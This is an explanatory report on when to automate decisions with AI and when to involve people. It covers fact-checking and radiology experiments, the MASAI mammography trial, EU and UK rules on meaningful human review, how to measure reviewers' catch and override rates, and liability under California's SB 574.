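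The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, regardless of how it is worded or which mix of cases it covers. If that holds, an institution can measure people's accuracy at each probability and use that single curve to predict the results of designs it has never tried.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. For each statement, they saw the probability that it was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and they could look things up themselves. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI where it gave a probability of 0.5, getting 62% of those statements right, but they would have done better to follow it where it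 gave less than 0.33 or more than 0.69. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, though this effect was too weak to make hiding the probability worthwhile.

In September 2024 a new group of 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The table compares their scores with the predictions from the first group's curve.

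| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the share of true statements among their cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
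| People decide everything | Only the share of true statements overall | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points. Selective automation beat both full automation and having people decide everything with the AI's help. An AI provides little useful information when it is unsure. Once it had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

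Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what an ideal formula could achieve by combining the AI's probabilities with the participants' own. It reached 75.3%, so dividing the cases captured nearly all the benefit of having both. Selective automation also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, including the statements that no one read.

The researchers then asked what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They ran Sol, with web search, on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the V(x) they had measured in 2024. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best division sent people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raised accuracy only to 86.7%. The benefit of involving people had shrunk from 2.3 percentage points to less than half a point. On most of the statements that still went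 to people, a person would barely beat the AI.

Having people decide everything with Sol's help would score 83.0%, worse than Sol alone. With GPT-4o, the same arrangement was slightly better than GPT-4o alone. The true gap for Sol may be larger, because some of its apparent errors were errors in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 of these apparent errors and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

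Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims to classify as eligible or not. Its AI classifies 600 of them with 0.95 confidence and the other 400 with 0.60 confidence. Officers who see the AI's answer are right on 88% of the high-confidence claims, because they sometimes overrule it wrongly, and on 74% of the low-confidence claims, because they can phone the claimant.

| Who decides | Correct among 600 confident claims | Correct among 400 uncertain claims | Total correct |
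|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 570 | 240 | 810 |
| Officers decide everything with AI advice | 528 | 296 | 824 |
| AI decides confident claims, officers the rest | 570 | 296 | 866 |

Selective automation gets 42 more claims right than giving officers advice on everything, and the officers handle 400 files instead of 1,000.

Now suppose the office buys a better AI, with a confidence of 0.98 on 950 claims and 0.60 on the other 50. Full automation gets 961 right, and selective automation gets 968. The officers still add as much on each claim they decide, but they decide far fewer claims. Under selective automation, the officers made 104 of the 134 errors with the first AI, but they make only 13 of the 32 with the better one. The other 19 are in claims that no officer sees, so an office that audits only its officers would miss most of the errors.

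The totals also depend on calibration. If the first AI were right on only 85% of the 600 claims it rates at 95%, selective automation would get 806 right instead of 866, and nothing on the screen would show that its ratings were too high. An institution can correct the probabilities by comparing them with known outcomes, but this requires it to keep establishing the right answer for some automated cases, even though those cases could be closed without it.

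### When people and AI rely on the same evidence

The fact-checkers helped because they could search the web and GPT-4o could not. Radiologists, however, usually look at the same image as their software. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared each reading with the combined opinion of five senior chest specialists. The AI came closer to that standard than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and made readings worse when it was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help.

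The radiologists gave the AI's predictions only about a quarter of the weight they deserved, and treated them as independent of their own readings although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The AI in this experiment used a 2019 design, so the right share of cases for each would be different today.

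The fact-checkers had also resisted good advice, but for a different reason. They trusted the AI roughly as much as they should have, but trusted themselves too much. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. A campaign to build trust in AI would therefore have done little for them, though it might help radiologists.

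Treating shared evidence as independent, which is called correlation neglect, can be a large error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, and an AI does the same. Because healthy people far outnumber sick ones, a flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient using different evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if both react to the same shadow on the same X-ray and therefore always agree, the AI's flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83.1%.

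Amin and colleagues build a general model of this mistake. A person and an AI each draw pieces of evidence from a common pool, and overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but combines them as if they had no evidence in common. AI advice then helps by adding new evidence, but it also leads the person to double-count evidence they already had. When the harm from double-counting is larger than the benefit of the new evidence, advice from an informative AI makes the person's decisions worse.

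In the model, a decision is an estimate of an unknown number, and its loss is the average squared error. Precision measures how informative a source is. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, h the precision of the person's own evidence, a the precision of the AI's evidence, and λ the overlap. The loss is 1/(p + h) for the person alone and 1/(p + a) for the AI alone. For the assisted person, it is 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a. With no overlap, the last term is zero and assistance always helps. The term grows as the overlap increases.

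The best arrangement is the one with the smallest loss. The table shows the switching points for three levels of overlap, assuming the person's own evidence is as informative as what everyone knows in advance (p = h). The AI's precision is given as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Assisted person is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
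| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

If the person already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm and the institution should withhold it. In this example, once overlap exceeds 75%, the assisted person never outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so the institution should switch directly from the person alone to the AI alone when the AI becomes the better judge.

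A strong enough AI should decide alone at every level of overlap. That conclusion holds only if people keep making the same mistake, because someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people to notice shared evidence, and training AI to predict what experts miss instead of what they already know. They leave measuring overlap in real professions to later research, so a hospital could not yet look up its own thresholds. The model also omits the radiologists' other mistake, giving AI too little weight, which should soften the effect of counting its evidence twice.

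This model conflicts with the V(x) method, which assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which a person and an AI always know the same things. If the display shows 0.5 because that is the AI's probability for each case, the person knows no more than that and is right half the time. But if the display groups equal numbers of cases that the AI knows to be true and cases that it knows to be false, and shows 0.5 for all of them, the person also knows the answers and gets every case right. The same displayed probability can therefore go with an accuracy of 50% or 100%.

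How much this matters depends on the design. When people see the AI's exact probability, the institution has measured their accuracy directly, including any effect of shared evidence. Predictions are less reliable for designs that hide or blur the number. In the fact-checking experiment, the largest prediction error was for people who decided everything without AI information. They did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. The error stayed small because their judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20).

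Predicting the effect of a new AI is riskier. GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web, so it may have found the same pages that the participants had used in 2024. If it did, people would help less on its uncertain cases than the old curve implies, and the small predicted benefit of involving them could disappear. An institution that upgrades its AI should therefore measure V(x) again. Where staff and the AI read the same image or file, it should also test any design that hides information before relying on a predicted score.

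### An AI score that decides how many people look

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a division of work between radiologists and AI on real patients in breast screening. Software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, so the AI did not decide any case alone. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, which was all that older computer-aided detection did.

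*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women were randomly assigned either to this arrangement or to the standard one, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. An interim analysis had already shown that the AI arrangement reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The main remaining question was whether reducing the workload meant that more cancers were missed.

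The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The AI arrangement would pass if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard one. The ratio of the AI arrangement's rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI arrangement passed.

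The same confidence interval is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without it, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The 20% margin is also a value judgement. At the rate under standard screening, it comes to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Passing the test means that any harm is probably smaller than that, but someone still has to decide whether the saved work would justify a harm just below the limit.

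The evidence on detection is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and following the women for longer would help show how many. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that researchers still need to study later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University.

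The trial shows that an institution can use AI to decide which mammograms get more human attention while a radiologist still reads every one. The results suggest that a second reader adds little on low-risk images. If so, a country short of radiologists can use that reader's time elsewhere. The trial can't show whether AI could safely clear mammograms by itself, because a radiologist read them all. It also doesn't separate the effect of the risk score from the effect of the marks.

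### What accuracy leaves out

The worked example and the fact-checking experiment counted every error equally. In a hospital, missing a cancer is usually much worse than recalling a healthy woman. If it is nine times as bad, a doctor should recall anyone whose chance of cancer is above 10%. If an AI estimates an 85% chance that a woman is healthy, she probably is, but the AI should not close her case, because her 15% chance of cancer is above that threshold. An institution can include these weights in the V(x) method by scoring each type of error according to how much harm it does, which will change the range of cases it automates. It first has to agree on the weights, which are easy to leave unstated when each professional applies their own.

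When some mistakes do more harm than others, the role that AI should have can also change. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites research on when to use AI in a patient's care. For low-risk patients, AI worked best as the first screen, which avoided unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, it worked best as a second opinion after the specialist, which reduced missed diagnoses. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, it was best not to use AI at all. This resembles the radiology experiment, in which the AI's uncertain predictions did harm.

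Average accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare cases. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, software that clears everyone is 99.9% accurate but detects no cases. A test set of 5,000 patients would contain about five with the disease, too few to show how well any system detects it. An AI can also be well calibrated on average but badly wrong about an unusual group.

Afroogh and colleagues argue for keeping people involved in high-risk work even where AI is better on average, because people may prevent rare but serious errors. But they also cite studies in which faulty AI misled specialists, so involving a person does not guarantee that errors will be caught. To avoid relying on the AI to recognise unusual cases, a hospital could send some patients' scans to a radiologist regardless of the AI's confidence, such as those of patients with implants or with conditions that rarely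 appear in the AI's test cases.

Many people want a person to decide, even if the decision is less accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, requiring people to decide every statement lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with selective automation. The predicted loss with GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points, so this requirement lowers accuracy more as AI improves. An institution that keeps every decision with people can use a simple display, because participants did as well with three levels as with exact probabilities.

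It may be worth paying people to decide a verdict or diagnose cancer, but harder to justify paying them to process a routine form. Afroogh and colleagues point out that patients often value the emotional support of doctors and nurses even when AI could diagnose as well or better. A patient who wants that support may care more about who explains the diagnosis than about who first read the scan. A hospital could ask its patients which of these matters to them before it pays radiologists to read every image.

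## Making human review effective

European Union and United Kingdom law pushes many institutions to have a person check AI decisions, whether or not the check makes those decisions more accurate. The rules set out in some detail the powers and knowledge a reviewer needs, but they set no minimum for how many errors the reviewer must catch. A reviewer who meets every legal requirement can still do more harm than good.

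### What the law asks of reviewers

The broadest rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two people must verify each match separately, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

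Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for fields such as recruitment, education, credit and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

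The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million over software that suspended drivers for suspected fraud and deactivated others for low ratings, without a person assessing the cases. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber plans to appeal and says it ended both practices years ago. Adding a reviewer who routinely approved the system's recommendations would probably not have been enough to comply, according to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*.

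In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Its rules on these decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published draft guidance on what counts as meaningful human review, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind its output, and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must do this for every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks don't count, and neither does having helped to design the system. The guidance is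 not settled, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's work on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. A code that courts must take into account is not due until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

This test matters for selective automation because any claims a benefits office leaves to its AI are still decided solely by automation. UK law usually allows this, but the office must provide safeguards, such as telling claimants about the automation and giving them a way to contest the result. The conditions are stricter when a decision relies on sensitive information such as health data.

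### Rejections that nobody reads

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about software that scores job applicants. Its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't show how common this is across the economy.

Most of the employers believed their managers made the decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a possible case in which software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

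Managers do this to save time. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. One manager spending five minutes on each would need 833 hours, or more than 20 working weeks. Employers buy the software to avoid that work.

Reviewers who read mainly the greens also put their effort in the wrong place. A weak candidate whom the software rates green still has to get through an interview, while a strong candidate whom it rates red has no chance unless somebody opens the file. The ICO lets employers choose between reviewing every candidate properly and admitting that the process is automated, which brings its own safeguards. For an employer with 10,000 applications, the second choice is probably more honest. Regularly checking a random sample of reds would show how many good candidates the software turns away.

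### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Reviewers often miss errors even when they do look. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) collects experiments in which doctors received wrong advice. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

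Nothing was at stake in this experiment, and the advice was wrong far more often than advice from any system in clinical use. Real reviewers might be more careful because a patient's health is at risk, or less alert because errors are rare.

An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The test was small and included unusually many AI errors, but the result is consistent with earlier evidence that radiologists took the absence of a mark from older mammogram software as reassurance.

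Article 14 relies partly on awareness of automation bias, but training may not be enough to prevent that bias. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, even though they could choose not to consult the model. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

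Some of this is ordinary deference to advice. The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A label warning that a recommendation came from a machine may therefore do little. Showing the AI's reasons might not help much either. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after the fact only approximate how the model reached its answer, and that a persuasive one can increase trust without making errors easier to spot.

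Other errors are invisible to anyone who sees one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors responding to alerts about individual patients could not tell from them how the model performed across the hospital.

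Reviewers also have practical reasons not to disagree with the AI. Accepting its answer takes one click, while changing it can mean writing an explanation, holding up the queue and taking the blame if the change is wrong. Kentucky's judges had the opposite incentive, since following the risk score often meant making the riskier choice.

### When review makes decisions worse

A reviewer can fix the AI's errors and can also spoil its correct answers. Let e be the AI's error rate. The catch rate, c, is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer puts right. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of its right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. Review fixes e·c of all cases and spoils (1 − e)·f of them, so it improves accuracy only if

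e·c > (1 − e)·f.

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 20 errors. Reviewers fix eight of them but overturn about 29 of the 980 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 98% to about 96%.

The table shows how the same reviewers would affect 1,000 decisions by better and worse AI systems.

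| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 29 | 41 |

These reviewers are useful as long as the AI is wrong more than about 7% of the time. If it were wrong only 2% of the time, they could spoil no more than about one in 120 of its correct answers and still break even. V(x), the measure of people's accuracy at each level of AI confidence, already includes both kinds of mistake, but an institution that measures them separately can see which one to work on. Both c and f will also change as the AI improves, because its remaining errors will be subtler and reviewers may trust it more.

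Wrongful overrides get less attention than automation bias, but they may explain some disappointing results. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts, but the trial did not test either explanation.

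This result can reverse if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose the 1,000 cases are benefit claims that the AI has refused. Review restores eight people's benefits and grants 29 claims that should have failed. The agency might well accept that, and it should if wrongly refusing someone is more than about 3.7 times as bad as wrongly paying someone (29.4 divided by 8). If the AI had instead approved all 1,000 claims, the same reviewers would stop eight wrong payments and take benefits away from 29 people who are entitled to them. An agency with these reviewers should have them check only refusals.

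### Measuring the reviewers

The inequality is of little use to an institution that doesn't know its own c and f. Ordinary work doesn't reveal them, because nobody knows which of the AI's answers were wrong. One way to find out is to plant errors. A supervisor adds cases with a deliberately wrong AI answer to the normal queue, records whether reviewers correct the answers, and removes the cases before anyone acts on them. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

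If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but because of chance the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 70%. Planting 400 errors would halve that range. A test with 100 is enough to identify reviewers who approve everything, but not to show that one department is slightly better than another.

The wrongful override rate, f, is harder to measure because it is small. The supervisor needs cases in which the AI's answer is known to be right. Even if reviewers override none of 100 such answers, f could still be about 3%, which was high enough to make review harmful in the example. To show that f is below the break-even point, the supervisor would need about 370 correct answers with no wrongful overrides.

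Planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones. A scan with the wrong patient's name is easier to catch than a subtle misreading, and a test full of obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are. The best source is a file of mistakes the AI has actually made. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who see one every few minutes will be more alert than usual.

### Changing how reviewers work

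Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the AI's. The old rule for mammogram software relied on trusting reviewers to read the images first, but newer software could enforce this by hiding its output until the reviewer has saved an answer. Sánchez presents forming an opinion first as the better way to rely on AI, but as a concept, and says nobody has demonstrated its effect on patients.

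Recording an opinion first also takes time. Northwestern's radiologists would lose much of the time they saved if they had to write their own report before seeing the AI's draft. A hospital could instead ask for a one-word answer first, such as "normal" or "abnormal", or require a full independent reading in a random tenth of cases.

Another option is to add a second reviewer, though how much this helps depends on who has to agree before an override takes effect. The next table again uses the AI that makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and reviewers who each catch 40% of errors and wrongly override 3% of correct answers. The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

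| Who can override the AI | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 8 | 29 | 41 |
| Either of two reviewers | 13 | 58 | 65 |
| Two reviewers who agree | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Any two of three reviewers | 7 | 3 | 16 |

If either reviewer can override alone, adding the second doubles the number of spoiled answers. Requiring both to agree makes review slightly useful instead of harmful, and it can add little work, because the second reviewer only has to read the 37 or so cases that the first wants to change. A majority vote among three reviewers works best, and the third would read only the cases on which the first two disagree, about 67 in 1,000.

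In practice, a second reader will help less than a fully independent one would, because people who read the same file tend to find the same cases confusing, and a reader who already knows a colleague's answer is hardly independent. Second readers also seem to matter less on easy cases, such as the low-risk mammograms in the MASAI trial.

Workload limits give reviewers time to check each case properly. An institution has to find its own limit, since there is no standard one, and it can do so by planting errors at different workloads and seeing when reviewers start to miss more of them. Suppose a benefits office finds that a proper check takes ten minutes. An officer who spends six hours a day checking can handle 36 claims, so if the office receives 1,000 claims a day, it needs 28 officers. If it has only ten, it would probably do better to choose 360 claims for a proper check than to have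 the officers skim all 1,000.

### Reading a log with almost no overrides

An override log records the AI's answer, the reviewer's final answer, the time spent and the reason for any change. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol argues that doctors should also record why they accepted a recommendation, and that "the system recommended it" is not a good enough reason. Sánchez proposes override rates as a safety indicator, but says researchers still need to validate them.

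Override rates are hard to interpret alone because they don't show how many errors reviewers missed. Suppose a log shows two overrides in 1,000 cases, both of them correct. The log would look the same whether the AI made two errors and the reviewers caught both, or it made 20 errors and the reviewers missed 18, or it made 100 and the reviewers missed 98.

An institution can tell these situations apart by having an expert re-read a random sample of the accepted answers without seeing what the AI decided. In a sample of 300, the expert should find no errors if the reviewers caught everything, about five if 18 remain, and about 30 if 98 remain. The institution could also plant errors to tell good reviewers from inattentive ones.

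The rest of the log can also show when officers aren't reading the files, as when they approve 20 pages in eight seconds. If the log includes reviewers' initial answers, it will show whether they agreed with the AI from the start or disagreed and then gave way. Reviewers who often give way may lack confidence or may have learned that overrides get them into trouble, and a manager would have to ask them which.

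A target for the number of overrides would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct answers.

### Building in distrust of the reviewers

Auditing the log is a different job from reviewing a case. The legal scholar Johann Laux distinguishes the two roles by whether the person can affect the AI system's initial decision. A first-degree overseer takes part in that decision, like a doctor who weighs an AI's diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. In 2022, for example, Meta's Oversight Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had removed from Facebook.

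Institutions need both case review and audits. A doctor reviewing a case can protect that patient from a wrong answer, but researchers had to examine thousands of hospital stays to discover how badly the sepsis model performed. The doctor needs medical knowledge, while an auditor may need statistics more. Under the ICO's draft guidance, only human involvement before a decision takes effect can stop it from being solely automated, so even an excellent audit can't replace case review.

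Laux argues that overseers in both roles can lack competence or have bad incentives, and that institutions should plan for this. He borrows the idea of institutionalised distrust from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their rules. For example, regular elections and independent courts guard against failure and misconduct by people in power, which makes it safer to trust them.

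Laux derives six principles from this. The first is justification, which for him includes evidence that people can do the reviewing an institution assigns to them. Ben Green had concluded from a survey of oversight policies that people mostly can't. Another principle, periodical mandates, would rotate auditors so that they have less reason to please a company in the hope of being rehired. Collective decisions guard against one person's bad motives and may cancel out individual biases. Laux thinks two reviewers are usually too few to improve accuracy this way and suggests adding a third, which is consistent with the arithmetic of majority voting.

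Limited competence of institutions means restricting each oversight body's powers and having other bodies with similar expertise check it. Justiciability and accountability would allow people harmed by a failed review to appeal or go to court. Transparency would require institutions to disclose whether human reviewers have any real influence and how well they perform in tests.

These principles come from democratic theory, and Laux designed them mainly for public bodies. He expects them to improve incentives more reliably than competence. They can also conflict, since rotation may remove an auditor who has just learned how a system works. Justification and transparency are the easiest to put into practice, because a hospital or benefits office that plants errors already has the numbers to publish. Laux wants the technical standards for the AI Act to require this disclosure. The Act itself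 does not, but the postponement of Article 14 gives the standards bodies more time to add the requirement.

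## Deciding who answers for an AI-assisted judgement

If a reviewer approves a wrong AI answer and a patient is harmed, someone has to explain the error, someone may face discipline, and someone has to pay compensation. Before AI, these responsibilities usually fell on the professional who made the judgement or on their employer. When software supplies part of the judgement, the candidates also include the developer and the licensing body.

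### What each candidate controls

*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews about AI in psychiatry in which some physicians expected to be liable themselves, while others expected it to be their institution or the developer. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the risk. To apply that rule, an institution has to work out what each party can change.

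The professional controls the individual case. A doctor can examine the patient again and a lawyer can look up the statute, but neither can retrain the model, and few can decide how many cases they get in a day. The employer decides the workload, which tool to buy, who checks its output and how much authority the checkers have. Some duties stay with the employer whatever software it buys. For example, a commentary on Mondaq notes that US lenders must still tell applicants why they were refused credit.

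The developer controls the design, the updates and the warnings, and may be the only party to see errors from every customer, but it does not see the patient or client. The licensing body decides who may practise and to what standard. It can suspend a careless doctor but usually has no such power over a software company, which holds no licence.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame often goes to the person who was nearest when the system failed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

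One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had kept the reactor running. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish objects that the popular account left out the people whose decisions had made those mistakes more likely.

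Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but Uber had assigned her alone to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and Bainbridge had warned decades earlier that people are bad at such monitoring.

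An institution can look for crumple zones before anything goes wrong by asking whether the person who would take the blame has the information, time and authority to prevent the error. A hiring manager who would need 833 hours to read every application doesn't have the time. A doctor whose software comes with instructions that make the user responsible for every result often lacks at least one of the three as well.

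### California's rules for lawyers

Law is a useful test of professional responsibility because some AI errors in legal work are easy to prove, such as citations to cases that don't exist. California's governor signed SB 574, a law on lawyers' use of generative AI, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". The law does not define "delegate", although Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) had raised the problem a month before the signing. A lawyer who files an AI draft without reading it has presumably delegated. It is much less clear whether a lawyer delegates by asking AI for a legal strategy, thinking it over and agreeing with it.

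The rules on checking are more precise. Lawyers must take "reasonable steps" to verify AI output and correct its errors, and must keep confidential information out of AI systems that unauthorised people can access. The standard is stricter for citations in court filings, each of which must be personally verified by a lawyer responsible for the filing, whether it came from AI or a colleague. Earlier drafts required the lawyer to have "read and verified" each citation, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Legislators dropped "read and", so the law does not specify how much of a case a lawyer has to read.

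Lawyers who use generative AI must disclose this to the court for every document they submit. This requirement has no exception for minor uses, so judges will learn little from the disclosure if most lawyers come to use AI for most documents.

The law makes the people who can check citations answer for bad ones. It adds the citation rule to California's existing section on sanctions, which lets a lawyer avoid a penalty by withdrawing or correcting a filing within 21 days. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the law firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers did. The court cannot fine a client for a citation that the client's lawyer failed to verify.

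Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately in place of a court, face tighter limits. They may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. If they want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record, they must first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys arbitrators* (2026) concluded from the bill's January version that California arbitrations could not use the AI arbitrator offered by the American Arbitration Association and its international division. The final law keeps the ban on delegation but sets no penalty for arbitrators who break it. Legislators also removed a sentence that made arbitrators responsible for the whole award regardless of any AI use.

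From January, lawyers must tell the judge about AI use, but SB 574 does not require judges to disclose their own use to lawyers. An earlier draft would have required judges to disclose when they or their staff relied on generative AI for a ruling. The final law only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its own standards.

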